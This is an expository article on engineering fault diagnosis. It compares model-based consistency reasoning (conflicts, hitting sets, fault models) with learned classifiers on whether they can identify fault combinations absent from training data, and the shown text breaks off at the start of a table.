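# Deductive and inductive fault diagnosis: can a learned classifier recognise fault combinations it has never seen?

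## Faults, fault combinations and two ways of diagnosing them

Fault diagnosis uses measurements and other observations to determine whether a technical system is healthy and, if not, which parts are faulty. Mechanics diagnose faults in cars and operators in chemical plants, and computers now do much of this work automatically in engines, power grids and factory machinery. Often a system has only one fault, but sometimes it has two or more at once, and the maintenance records may contain each fault alone but never the combination.

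Standards bodies define "fault" in slightly different ways. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as a deviation of at least one property of the system from its acceptable or usual condition. Electropedia's *fault* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as an "inability to perform as required, due to an internal state". A pump bearing that has begun to wear while the pump still delivers its full flow has a fault by IFAC's definition, but arguably not by Electropedia's. Diagnosis usually needs IFAC's wider definition, because the aim is to catch trouble early. Electropedia's *failure* (2015) defines a failure as the event that results in a fault.

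*Assumption-based Design of Hybrid Diagnosis Systems* (Jung and Krysander, 2024) uses "fault mode" for the complete set of faults present in a system. An empty set means the system is healthy, and a set of two or more faults is a fault combination. (Reliability engineers may know the term in another sense, since Electropedia's entry *failure mode* (2015) lists "fault mode" as a deprecated name for the manner in which a failure occurs.) Detection establishes that something is wrong, and isolation establishes which fault or faults are responsible. Jung and Krysander define a diagnosis as a statement about the system's health that is consistent with the observations. One set of observations can therefore have several diagnoses, and usually does.

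### A switch and a lamp

Jung and Krysander's example is a lamp controlled by a switch. The power supply and wiring are sound, but the switch can stick open, so current never flows, or stick closed, so it always flows. The lamp can break, so it never lights. The switch cannot stick both ways at once, which leaves six fault modes. An observer sees the position of the switch and whether the lamp is lit. "Position" has to mean the commanded position, which is where somebody has set the handle. If it meant the true state of the contacts, a switch stuck closed could never appear as open.

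The lamp lights if and only if the contacts are closed and the lamp works. This rule determines what every fault mode produces.

| Fault mode | Lamp when switch is set to open | Lamp when switch is set to closed |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | dark | lit |
| Switch stuck open | dark | dark |
| Switch stuck closed | lit | lit |
| Lamp broken | dark | dark |
| Stuck open and lamp broken | dark | dark |
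| Stuck closed and lamp broken | dark | dark |

Sorting the same facts by observation gives the possible diagnoses.

| Switch set to | Lamp | Possible diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Open | dark | no fault; stuck open; lamp broken; stuck open and lamp broken; stuck closed and lamp broken |
| Open | lit | stuck closed |
| Closed | dark | stuck open; lamp broken; stuck open and lamp broken; stuck closed and lamp broken |
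| Closed | lit | no fault; stuck closed |

Jung and Krysander's printed table differs in one place, where it lists "stuck closed" alone as a possible diagnosis when the switch is set to closed and the lamp is dark. But a switch stuck closed passes current, so a working lamp would light. Their text also makes "stuck open" a candidate when the switch is set to closed and the lamp is lit, but a switch stuck open would block the current and leave the lamp dark.

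Jung and Krysander call a fault mode F isolable from another mode G if F can explain at least one observation that G cannot, and they call F detectable if it is isolable from the fault-free mode. All five faulty modes in the lamp circuit are detectable. However, four of them explain exactly the same observations, because in each the lamp stays dark whatever anyone does with the switch. No method, deductive or learned, can distinguish between those four using only these two readings. A diagnosis system can therefore miss the combination "stuck closed and lamp broken" in this circuit without having reasoned or learned badly.

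Isolability is not always symmetric. A large leak in a tank can produce readings that a healthy tank would never give, so the leak is isolable from health. But a leak can also be so small that every reading looks healthy, so health is not isolable from the leak, and no reading proves that the tank is healthy.

### Reasoning from a model and learning from examples

Working out the two tables was a small example of deductive diagnosis. It used a description of how the parts behave to derive every fault mode that could explain the observations, and it required no data from broken lamps. Larger systems can be diagnosed without writing out every mode, chiefly by looking for conflicts, which are sets of components that cannot all be working correctly given the observations.

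Inductive diagnosis starts from past cases. Someone collects readings, labels each with the fault that was present, and uses an algorithm to find a rule that predicts the label from the readings. With enough records of broken lamps, the algorithm can learn to recognise one without any explanation of why a broken lamp stays dark.

The algorithm learns from labelled cases called training data. The developers hold back other labelled cases, the test data, to measure how well the learned rule works on cases that were not used in training. This rule is called a classifier. A multi-class classifier gives each case exactly one label from a fixed list. A multi-label classifier gives a separate yes or no for each fault, so it can report several at once. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, chose the multi-label form for rolling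 bearings, which can have damage to the inner ring, the outer ring and the balls at the same time. A multi-class system could have an extra label for every combination, but they consider this often impractical, and most public datasets hold few examples of combined faults.

Suppose a voltmeter across the lamp shows full voltage while the switch is set to open and the lamp is dark. The voltage means that the switch contacts are stuck closed, and since the lamp is dark despite it, the lamp is broken. The only diagnosis consistent with the model is that both faults are present, even if they have never occurred together before.

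A multi-class classifier trained only on the healthy circuit and the three single faults, with one label for each, cannot correctly diagnose a stuck-closed switch combined with a broken lamp, because it has no label for the combination. A multi-label classifier trained on the same data can report both faults, but whether it does depends on what it has learned. It will be right if one output detects the stuck switch from "voltage although the switch is set to open" and another detects the broken lamp from "voltage but no light". But the same training data also fit a cruder rule, that a stuck-closed switch always comes with a lit lamp, and a classifier that has learned this rule will get the combination wrong.

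### Where the labels are loose

"Deductive" is a fair name for deriving the list of possible diagnoses. It fits less well once somebody has to choose from the list.

Poole, in *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis*, worked through the point in 1989 with two batteries in series. A healthy battery gives between 1.2 and 1.6 volts, and a meter across the pair reads 1.456. Two healthy batteries would give at least 2.4, so at least one is abnormal. That is a deduction, and knowledge of healthy behaviour supports nothing more specific. Then add descriptions of two faults: a flat battery gives between 0.3 and 1.2 volts and a shorted one gives zero. Three explanations now fit the reading. The first battery is shorted and the second healthy, or the reverse, or both are flat. (One healthy and one flat battery would together give more than 1.5 volts.)

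Logic alone does not determine which diagnosis is correct. A preference for the fewest faults favours a single short circuit, but if someone put both batteries into the torch on the same day, two flat batteries are probably the cause.

Abduction is the search for assumptions that would explain an observation, whereas consistency-based diagnosis looks for faults that are merely compatible with it. Poole distinguishes the two by the direction of proof. In abduction, a diagnosis and the background knowledge together imply the observations, while in consistency-based diagnosis the observations imply that at least one of the diagnoses holds. Theseider Dupré, in *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited*, counts consistency-based reasoning as a form of deduction and shows that the two approaches give the same diagnoses whenever the model predicts one exact value for each observable.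 This condition holds for the lamp circuit but not for the batteries, because "flat" predicts only a range of voltages. Poole avoids this problem by making the voltage part of the hypothesis.

The other way to choose a diagnosis is by probability. In the circuit without the voltmeter, four fault modes remain when the lamp stays dark in both switch positions. This example uses invented figures: one lamp in 100 is broken, one switch in 1,000 is stuck open, one in 1,000 is stuck closed, and lamps and switches fail independently. Each of the four fault modes would certainly leave the lamp dark, so Bayes' rule only rescales their starting probabilities. A broken lamp alone gets about 90.8%, a switch stuck open alone 9.0%, and each of the two combinations 0.09%.

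Jung and Krysander distinguish these two operations. Rejecting a diagnosis means showing that it cannot explain the observations, while ranking orders the remaining diagnoses without removing any. The figures above are a good reason to replace the lamp first, but the combinations should still be considered, because if the new lamp glows with the switch set to open, the switch was stuck closed all along. In large systems, even ranking becomes difficult. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, notes that the number of possible fault states grows exponentially, so some algorithms look only for the most probable one.

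Systems that learn from data can be hard to classify too. *Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability* (2026) presents a system that learns solely from recordings of fault-free operation. Before training, experts or plant documents supply a list of candidate faults and the variables that each one disturbs. In use, the system returns one candidate, a group of candidates that it cannot separate, or no diagnosis. It can therefore name a fault without having seen an example of any fault. Jung and Krysander go further and argue that the important distinction is whether a system has measurements that chosen faults do not affect, rather than whether it is model-based or data-driven. Such measurements allow the system to reject diagnoses without having seen the faults. "Deductive" and "inductive" are still useful words for where the knowledge comes from, but a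 real system may well draw on both sources.

### Why combinations outrun the data

A system of 20 components, each either healthy or faulty, has 20 possible single faults, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. It has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible states in all, including the one with no faults. If each component can be faulty in two ways, the total is 3^20, or about 3.5 billion.

A laboratory that could set up and record one state an hour, day and night, would need eight days for the 190 pairs and about 120 years for the million states. Waiting for the combinations to occur in service is no better. If each component is faulty for a thousandth of the time, independently of the others, a given pair of faults is present for a millionth of the time, or roughly half a minute a year. Real faults are often linked, with one causing another, so some pairs are much more common than this, but the rest are still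 as rare.

So no training set for a system of any substantial size will cover all the combinations, but a learner does not necessarily need an example of each. Twenty yes-or-no outputs can express all 1,048,576 states, and Tematelewo describes predicting each fault separately, with one classifier per component, as the customary way to avoid the "combinatorial explosion". But whether each output is still right when other faults are present depends on how the faults affect one another's symptoms.

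### Three kinds of novelty

A case can be new to a diagnosis system in different ways, and researchers are not always careful to say which they mean.

An unseen case may involve a new kind of fault, such as a blown fuse in the lamp circuit, which is not in the list of faults. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) defines the problem formally. The training data carry labels for the healthy state and the known faults, while the test data also contain fault categories absent from training. The model has to classify the known categories correctly and reject everything else as unknown, but it is not expected to name the new fault.

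An unfamiliar case may be a new combination of known faults, like the stuck switch with the broken lamp. Answering "unknown" is then safe but unhelpful, because each fault is familiar and a useful diagnosis would name them all.

A known fault may also appear under new operating conditions, such as a different speed or load. *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (2024), a survey, describes unforeseen conditions as frequent in industry. *Multi-modal cross-domain mixed fusion model with dual disentanglement for fault diagnosis* (2025) includes a demanding test in which models train on several constant working conditions and are then tested on conditions that vary over time. Moving to a different machine is a bigger shift, since the bearing model, the sensors and their mounting may all change along with speed and load. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model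 for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) reports diagnostic accuracy below 50% on every unseen machine dataset but one, where it reached 63.32%. Accuracy at telling healthy machines from faulty ones was higher, generally 60% to 90%.

These results give little evidence about whether a learned classifier can recognise an unseen combination. The clearest test would use familiar faults and the same operating conditions as in training, so that only the combination is new. Experiments often introduce several kinds of novelty at once. In *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization*, Zhu, Long and Yuan (2026) trained their system on bearings from a Paderborn University dataset that were healthy, had inner-ring damage or had outer-ring damage. The test bearings also included combined faults, and in all eight tasks the speed, the torque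 or the force on the bearing differed from training as well. The correct response to a combined fault was "unknown", so a system could score perfectly without identifying the faults in a combination, and a maintenance crew would still have to open the machine to find out what they were.

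## How a model of correct behaviour finds combinations nobody has recorded

The voltmeter in the lamp circuit revealed two faults at once because the lamp and the switch had separate rules, and each rule stayed true whatever happened to the other part. Two papers turned this kind of reasoning into a general method, consistency-based diagnosis. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, set out the logic. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, described the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), a program they had tried on many digital circuits. Earlier programs of this type had concentrated on finding one faulty component that explained every symptom, but GDE could also find combinations of faults.

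### Conflicts and minimal diagnoses

Reiter defines a system as a pair, (SD, COMPONENTS). COMPONENTS is a finite list of parts. SD, the system description, is a set of logical sentences about how the parts behave and connect. Another set of sentences, OBS, records observations such as "input A is 3".

The sentences in SD use the symbol AB, short for "abnormal". AB(c) means that component c is faulty, and ¬AB(c), with the sign for "not", means that c is working. For a multiplier M1 with inputs A and C and output X, the sentence is:

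¬AB(M1) → X = A × C

The arrow means "implies". The formula specifies the output of a working multiplier, but a faulty one may output anything, including the right answer. Pill and de Kleer (2024) call this type of description a weak fault model in *Challenges for Model-Based Diagnosis*, a survey of the field's open problems.

Something is wrong if the observations contradict the assumption that every component works. In symbols, the following set is then inconsistent, meaning that its sentences cannot all be true together:

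SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∈ COMPONENTS}

Here ∪ merges sets and ∈ means "belongs to". To restore consistency, the diagnostician has to give up the assumption of health for some of the components. Reiter defines a diagnosis as a minimal set Δ ⊆ COMPONENTS for which this set is consistent:

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∈ COMPONENTS ∖ Δ}

Δ is the set of components presumed faulty, ⊆ means "is a subset of", and COMPONENTS ∖ Δ is the set of all other components. Δ is minimal if removing any one component from it brings the contradiction back. A minimal set can still have two or more members. Reiter calls the minimality requirement the principle of parsimony, and without it "everything is broken" would normally count as a diagnosis. Jung and Krysander use "diagnosis" for any consistent explanation, minimal or not, so Reiter's kind will be called a "minimal diagnosis" here.

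The minimal diagnoses of a system with n components can be found from its conflicts, without testing all 2^n subsets of the components. A set of components {c1, …, ck} is a conflict if SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c1), …, ¬AB(ck)} is inconsistent, which means that at least one of these components must be faulty. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict. Reiter proved that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts.

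The proof uses the fact that Δ can be the complete list of faulty components only if all the other components could be working at the same time. They could be if no conflict lies entirely among them, which is true exactly when Δ contains a member of every conflict.

### Three multipliers and two adders

De Kleer and Williams illustrate the method with a circuit already familiar to researchers in the field. Its inputs are A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3.

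| Component | Calculation | Result if everything works |
|---|---|---|
| M1 (multiplier) | X = A × C | 6 |
| M2 (multiplier) | Y = B × D | 6 |
| M3 (multiplier) | Z = C × E | 6 |
| A1 (adder) | F = X + Y | 12 |
| A2 (adder) | G = Y + Z | 12 |

X, Y and Z are inside the circuit, and at first the technician measures only the two outputs. F is 10 and G is 12.

If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, the output F would be 12. It is 10, so {M1, M2, A1} is the first conflict.

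The second conflict involves G, the output that looks right. If M1 and A1 work, X is 6, and because F is 10, Y has to be 4. If M3 also works, Z is 6. A working A2 would then add 4 and 6 to give 10, but G is 12. So {M1, M3, A1, A2} is also a conflict. M2 is not in it because the reasoning does not depend on M2 working.

M1 and A1 each appear in both conflicts, so either one alone is a hitting set. M2 appears only in the first conflict, so it must be combined with a component from the second. Combining it with M1 or A1 would not be minimal, so the only options are M3 and A2. The circuit therefore has four minimal diagnoses: {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. The model also gives the internal values that each diagnosis requires.

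| Minimal diagnosis | X | Y | Z | What the faulty components do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {M1} | 4 | 6 | 6 | M1 gives 4 instead of 6 |
| {A1} | 6 | 6 | 6 | A1 gives 10 instead of 12 |
| {M2, M3} | 6 | 4 | 8 | M2 gives 4 and M3 gives 8, both instead of 6 |
| {M2, A2} | 6 | 4 | 6 | M2 gives 4 instead of 6; A2 gives 12 instead of 10 |

In the diagnosis {M2, M3}, one multiplier's result is 2 too low and the other's is 2 too high. A2 adds the two results, so the errors cancel and G is 12, the correct value. This masking would mislead anyone who took a correct output as proof that the components behind it were working. The derivation used neither a record of M2 and M3 failing together nor a description of how a multiplier fails.

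However, the method "found" this pair only by not ruling it out. The five components have 2^5 = 32 possible combinations of healthy and faulty, and the two conflicts eliminate only five: no fault at all, M2 alone, M3 alone, A2 alone, and M3 with A2. The other 27 remain possible, including nine of the ten pairs. A weak fault model rarely misses a new combination, partly because it rules out so few.

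More measurements shorten the list. GDE chooses the measurement that should, on average, leave the least uncertainty about which components are faulty, which in this circuit is X. X is 6 if only A1 is faulty and 4 if only M1 is. Y and Z would be 6 in both cases, so measuring them first would probably reveal little.

Suppose M2 and M3 are the faulty pair. X reads 6, so M1 no longer explains the fault, and A1 becomes the most likely explanation. If only A1 were faulty, Y would be 6, but it reads 4. M2 has inputs of 2 and 3 and should output 6, so it must be faulty, and the remaining minimal diagnoses are {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. Z then reads 8, which shows that M3 is faulty. With three extra measurements, the technician has identified a combination that nobody had recorded.

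GDE needs the probability that each component is faulty, and it treats failures as independent. If each component is faulty one time in 100, any particular single fault is initially 99 times as probable as any particular pair. The pair M2 and M3 is even less probable because their errors would also have to cancel exactly. As with the lamp, the most likely repair comes first and the other diagnoses stay on the list.

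### What fault models add and what they cost

A weak fault model allows a faulty part to do anything, so it permits some silly explanations. The University of Edinburgh's *Knowledge Engineering* lectures give the example of a battery and several bulbs, some lit and some dark. One consistent diagnosis is that the battery is empty and the lit bulbs are the faulty ones, since they shine without power.

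*Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (de Kleer and Williams, 1989) dealt with this by giving each component a list of possible modes. A valve might be open, closed, clogged or leaky, and the model describes how it behaves in each mode. Pill and de Kleer call this a strong fault model. A diagnosis then states which component has failed and how, which helps whoever has to repair it.

The 1989 paper uses three inverters in a row, A, B and C. An inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The input is 0, so the final output should be 1, but it is 0. With a weak model, all three are equally suspect. Now suppose an inverter can fail only by sticking at 1. A should output 1 anyway, so sticking at 1 would not explain the wrong output. C cannot be stuck at 1, because its output is 0. B must therefore be faulty.

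The same reasoning shows that C is healthy, a conclusion no weak model could support. *"Physical Negation"* (Struss and Dressler, 1989) extended GDE so that it could prove components correct and reject implausible diagnoses.

A strong model also rules out a shortcut that works with a weak one. With a weak model, adding faulty components to a diagnosis always gives another consistent diagnosis, so a program can find the minimal diagnoses and assume that every larger combination containing one of them is possible too. With the strong model in the inverter example, {B} is a diagnosis but {B, C} is not, because a faulty C would have given 1. *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1992) makes the general point that minimal diagnoses are not always an adequate summary of the rest.

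The search also gets much bigger, because n components with up to m modes each have as many as m^n possible states instead of 2^n. De Kleer and Williams tested their program, Sherlock, on circuits of up to 400 gates with four modes each. The largest had 4^400 possible states, a number with 241 digits, compared with 121 digits for 2^400. Sherlock concentrated on the most probable states, which is usually reasonable but leaves rare combinations until last.

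Friedrich and colleagues, in *Physical Impossibility Instead of Fault Models*, proposed a remedy that needs less computation. The modeller adds a statement of what no bulb can do, such as shine without power, instead of describing every way a bulb can fail. For models made of simple if-then rules (Horn clauses), they showed that the time to find a first diagnosis grows only polynomially with this approach, while it can grow exponentially with full fault models. Finding all the diagnoses can take exponential time either way.

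A strong model can also give a wrong diagnosis if its list of modes is incomplete. Suppose inverter C is stuck at 0, but the modeller believed that inverters stick only at 1. The deduction above would still lead to B, which would be wrong. De Kleer and Williams therefore gave every component an additional "unknown" mode with no predicted behaviour, so that no observation can contradict it. With C in the unknown mode, {B, C} is possible again, as in the weak model, but it has a low probability.

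### When the model leaves something out

Consistency-based diagnosis guarantees its answers only relative to the model and the observations. The multiplier circuit can show how badly this may go.

Suppose all five components work, but the wire that carries the lowest binary digit of input A to M1 has broken, so M1 receives a 0 in its place. A is 3, which is 11 in binary, so M1 receives 10, which is 2. It correctly multiplies 2 by 2 and gives 4. F is then 10 and G is 12, as before. The technician measures X, finds 4, and compares it with the 6 that M1 should produce. The only minimal diagnosis left is {M1}. By the rules of the method, M1 must be faulty, but it works correctly, and a new multiplier would give the same result.

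Every step of that deduction was valid, but the model was incomplete because it had no wires that could break. De Kleer and Williams's theory allows wires as components and assumptions such as "no short circuits", so a modeller could repair this gap. But even this five-component circuit has ten signals, counting inputs, internal values and outputs, and any two of their wires might touch, so the modeller would have to consider 45 possible short circuits.

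Pill and de Kleer give an example in which the connection missing from the model is also missing from the circuit diagram. A resistor overheats and slowly destroys a capacitor beside it on the board. The diagnosis correctly identifies the capacitor as faulty, but after a technician replaces it, the resistor starts heating the new one. The program could find the cause only if the model included heat and the physical distances between parts. Pill and de Kleer write that the field has no concrete way to measure how much confidence a model deserves. A model may also contain a mistake, which can make the program report a fault in a healthy machine.

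Minimal diagnoses can also miss a fault that causes another fault. Pill and de Kleer say that models rarely include such faults, and they describe an amplifier whose output stage develops a short circuit but keeps working. The extra load burns out a transistor in the stage before it, and the amplifier goes silent. Both stages are now faulty, but the burnt-out stage is enough to explain the silence, so the only minimal diagnosis contains just that stage. Because the diagnosis omits the short circuit, the repaired stage will soon burn out again.

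Reiter's notation can express the link between the two faults as AB(output stage) → AB(earlier stage). Adding this rule would not change the minimal diagnosis, because it still allows the earlier stage to fail on its own. Only the reverse rule, that the earlier stage never fails unless the output stage has a short circuit, would force both faults into the minimal diagnosis. Few engineers could justify including that rule, because transistors burn out for other reasons too. In practice, finding the second fault requires probabilities, an inspection or a mechanic who asks why the transistor failed.

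Shared causes also distort the ranking. De Kleer and Williams admit in their 1989 paper that the assumption of independent failures is "sometimes unfounded". Suppose two multipliers share a chip that overheats one time in 200, disabling both. A model that treats them as independent, each faulty one time in 100, gives a probability of one in 10,000 that both are faulty, which is at least 50 times too low. The double fault is still logically possible, but a program that examines only the most probable states may never reach it.

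Deduction can handle a shared cause if the model includes relationships that the cause disturbs. Tematelewo studied networks of rain gauges, in which a dust storm can block several neighbouring gauges at once. A blocked gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading. Existing checks detected scattered faults well but struggled with large clusters, where a gauge's neighbours may be blocked too. Tematelewo combined probabilities with consistency-based diagnosis and reasoned about all the gauges together. Two of the resulting methods detected clustered faults better than the existing checks did.

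The early models also left out time. GDE assumed that a measured value stays the same and that no component's behaviour depends on time, which excludes intermittent loose contacts and even healthy components with a memory. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, already regarded simple, static devices as a solved problem. They saw difficulties with devices that change over time, complicated devices, and components that fail in ways the program does not consider. Researchers have since extended the method to systems that change over time, but Pill and de Kleer still describe systems that mix continuous and on-off behaviour as very challenging.

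### The work of building a model

All this reasoning needs a model, which takes effort to build. *Model-Based System Engineering for Diagnostics* (America and Nägele, 2026) describes a recent industrial project by the Dutch research organisation TNO and the printer manufacturer Canon Production Printing. The team modelled one complex module of a large production printer that was still under development. Their software converts the model into a network of probabilities, so it ranks the suspect components instead of computing hitting sets, but it too starts from a description of the components and how they depend on one another.

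The model included 127 components (more than 95% of those in the module) and over 200 functions. It also included 65 error messages and other observable signs (about half of the relevant ones) and 24 diagnostic tests (about 30% of the relevant ones). Many of the missing items did not exist yet because the printer was unfinished. The work took three to four person-months. Drawing up the model took only a fraction of that time, and most of the rest was spent collecting information about the printer and understanding it.

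The experts mostly agreed on what the parts were, but describing what each part did was much harder, partly because they shared no sufficiently detailed account of it. For each component, the modellers only had to work out how its failure would affect the functions and components directly connected to it. The software then derived the effects on the whole machine. The same division of work makes the multiplier circuit manageable.

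Canon's engineers judged the resulting diagnostic procedures reasonable because they led to the faulty component without too much unnecessary work. That is encouraging about the effort modelling takes, but it is little evidence about fault combinations, because the engineers were judging how the procedures found a single faulty component. The team also simplified the model by assuming that a component's functions either all work or all fail, and by leaving out some detail to keep calculation times down. Even so, each diagnostic step could take 10 to 30 seconds on a laptop, which is longer than a mechanic would need for some of the tests.

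A model also needs maintenance. Pill and de Kleer count it as an advantage that engineers who change one part need to remodel only that part, whereas a classifier needs retraining. The printer's design kept changing, and at first every update would have meant adding the diagnostic information again by hand. America and Nägele solved this by storing the information in the same engineering model as the design. They consider a model built solely for diagnosis hard to justify in ordinary industry, and they report that commercial tools for such models are mostly used for safety-critical or mission-critical systems, such as aircraft and military equipment. But they think a new model could be worth building if it replaced the laborious spreadsheets in which many companies list possible failures and their effects.

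Learning the model from data could save work, and this is easier for a model of healthy behaviour than for a model of cause and effect. *Fusing Causality, Reasoning, and Learning for Fault Management and Diagnosis* (Cimatti, Pill and Diedrich, 2024) reports on a research seminar whose participants found models of cause and effect difficult to write by hand and even harder to learn, because learning them takes a large amount of data, including data on situations that hardly ever occur. For fault combinations, those are the data that are missing. Data on healthy behaviour are easier to get, since most machines spend most of their time working. The same search for conflicts can then use the differences between the learned model's predictions and the actual measurements.

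## The argument that a classifier must fail on unseen combinations

A classifier learns about faults from examples, and most fault combinations have no examples. Critics conclude that it must fail when one of these combinations occurs. Struss (2008) argues in *Model-based Problem Solving* that even in a moderately complex system, nobody can expect to have met every fault in practice, let alone every combination of independent faults. Struss adds that a new car model has no fault records at all, and its owner would not accept waiting a year for the workshop to gain experience. Nobody would want to gather that experience from faults in aircraft or nuclear power plants.

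Applied to classifiers, the argument consists of three claims: the classifier has no label for the combination, examples of single faults do not determine what the combination looks like, and the classifier gives no warning that the case is new. These problems arise under different conditions and have different remedies, so a classifier can avoid one and still fail because of another.

### From expert systems to classifiers

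The argument began as a criticism of expert systems, programs built from the rules of experienced people. Davis, Shrobe and colleagues (1982), in *Diagnosis Based on Description of Structure and Function*, contrasted such "empirical associations" between symptoms and causes with reasoning from how a circuit is built and what its parts do. Davis (1983), in *Diagnosis via Causal Reasoning*, compared the second approach to the way an engineer can troubleshoot a device from its schematics without having seen one like it.

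Struss illustrates the weakness of the rules with a car. The rule "if the headlights or rear lights are on, the battery is not flat" works in a car with one battery, but it can fail in a car with two, because the lights may be running off the good one. The rule does not include the number of batteries, so a mechanic cannot tell from the rule where it stops being true, but could see this immediately from a wiring diagram.

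Jackson (1989) concluded in *Applications of nonmonotonic logic to diagnosis* that a method needing only knowledge of correct behaviour "ought to be able to diagnose faults which have never occurred before", which would include unseen combinations. But some of the early programs could not handle combinations either. Jackson notes that DART, a program for diagnosing digital circuits, assumed that the device had only one fault.

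Davis's program also started by assuming a single fault. In one example, a six-bit adder gave 36 for 21 + 19 and 4 for 1 + 19. Three parts could each explain the first error and two others could each explain the second, but no single part could explain both. The program then dropped the assumption that the circuit diagram was correct. It looked for a bridge, an accidental connection between neighbouring pins, and further tests confirmed one. Davis suggested trying seven kinds of explanation in order, with multiple failures fourth.

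Davis and Hamscher (1988), advocates of the model-based approach, judged in *Model-Based Reasoning* that researchers understood reasonably well how to diagnose from a model, but not how to model complex devices or choose the right model for a task.

Recent statements of the argument tend to be more practical. Pill and de Kleer see an advantage in models after a design change, and it extends to combinations of faults because nobody has to work out their effects again. Nägele, Barbini and colleagues (2025), in *From knowledge graphs to probabilistic models for system-level diagnostics*, accept that learning from data works for common failures and use design information for rare ones. With ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, they built a model covering ten subsystems. It reached a satisfactory diagnosis in all three past cases they tried. That is a small test, and they do not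 describe any of the cases as a combination of faults.

The criticism of expert systems also applies to classifiers because both depend on past cases. But a classifier's designer can choose what form the learned rule may take, and that choice can supply some of the information missing from those cases.

### No label for the combination

A multi-class classifier for a machine with two possible faults might have the labels "healthy", "fault 1" and "fault 2". Like the multi-class classifier for the lamp circuit, it has no label for both faults together, and more data, better sensors or a better algorithm would not add one. The claim that a classifier must fail on unseen combinations is therefore strictly true for this kind of classifier, and an experiment can only show which wrong label it gives when both faults are present.

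A classifier that must choose one label from a list cannot report a combination missing from that list, but this limitation comes from the list rather than from learning. DART did not learn from data, and it had the same limitation because its list of hypotheses contained only single faults. A multi-label classifier avoids the problem because it can assign several labels at once. Vieira and colleagues trained one on single bearing faults and found that it could report combined ones.

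Adding a fourth label, "both faults", does not solve the problem by itself. Standard training raises the probability of the correct label on each example and lowers the others. If no example is labelled "both faults", training only lowers that label's probability, and nothing teaches the classifier when to output it.

### Single faults do not determine the combination

Suppose the machine has two sensors, each reading 0 when there is no fault. Fault 1 alone changes the readings to (1, 0), and fault 2 alone changes them to (0, 1). Here are two ways the machine might behave when both faults are present.

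| State of the machine | Readings if the effects add | Readings if the effects cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Fault 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Fault 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Both faults | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The training data come from the first three rows, which are the same in both worlds. Given the same data (and the same random numbers, if it uses any), a learning algorithm returns the same rule, and that rule gives the same answer to any particular reading in both worlds. Adding more recordings of the same three states would not help, because they cannot distinguish the two worlds.

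One could object that this need not make the learner less accurate. It could answer "both faults" whenever the reading is (1, 1). That answer would be correct if the effects add, and harmless if they cancel, because the reading would then never occur. In the second case, no rule can distinguish the combination from a healthy machine.

We can answer the objection by adding a third fault, which gives (0, 2) when it occurs alone. In machine A, the effects of all faults add. In machine B, fault 1 also halves any signal that reaches sensor 2. When fault 1 occurs alone, sensor 2 has no signal to halve, so fault 1 still gives (1, 0), and the single-fault recordings from the two machines are identical.

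| Faults present | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |

A reading of (1, 1) means faults 1 and 2 in machine A, but faults 1 and 3 in machine B. A rule learned from the single faults gives the same answer for both machines, so it is wrong for at least one of them. An engineer who knew about the halving could model it along with the three faults and diagnose both machines correctly.

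The learner therefore needs something that the single-fault recordings do not contain, such as an assumption that effects add, knowledge from the wiring that fault 1 cannot affect sensor 2, or a recording of a combination. A single recording of faults 1 and 2 together would distinguish machine A from machine B. An engineer who assumes that the halving applies to every signal could also use that recording to work out what faults 1 and 3 look like together. Struss remarks that a broken-down car usually has only one or two broken components, so recording some well-chosen pairs could cover much of what occurs in practice.

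Even when the effects do add, the learner has to find a rule that uses that fact. Two rules for detecting fault 1 fit the original three training states perfectly: "sensor 1 reads more than 0.5" and "sensor 1 reads at least 0.5 more than sensor 2". Only the first rule detects fault 1 at (1, 1). A designer who knows that fault 2 cannot affect sensor 1 can exclude the second rule by basing the output for fault 1 on sensor 1 alone.

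This does not make learning hopeless, since every rule that applies beyond its examples depends on an assumption. A classifier trained on fault 1 at readings of 1 and 2 needs an assumption to diagnose that fault at 1.5. Deduction needs assumptions too, as the broken wire in the multiplier circuit showed, and an engineer who did not know about the halving would deduce the wrong pair of faults in machine B. Both kinds of system should be judged by whether their assumptions are true of the machine.

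A deductive system with the same two sensors does no better than a classifier when the two faults cancel to (0, 0). A healthy machine would also give (0, 0), so there is no conflict, and the only minimal diagnosis is that no part is faulty. In the multiplier circuit, two errors also cancelled at one output, but they could still be detected because the other output was wrong. To detect the faults here, the machine needs another sensor, placed where their effects have not yet cancelled.

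### No warning that the case is new

A wrong diagnosis does less damage if it comes with a warning. But Jung and Krysander point out that a multi-class classifier always returns the most likely of its labels, even when the readings are very different from the training data. In *Model Completeness Assumptions*, Stanley (2010) considers conventional neural networks especially prone to this problem and says they may be unable to give any warning.

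For example, suppose a classifier takes readings x and y from sensors 1 and 2, and has learned to give "healthy" a score of 5, "fault 1" a score of 10x and "fault 2" a score of 10y. It turns these scores into probabilities in the usual way, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

| Readings | Actual state | Healthy | Fault 1 | Fault 2 |
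|---|---|---|---|---|
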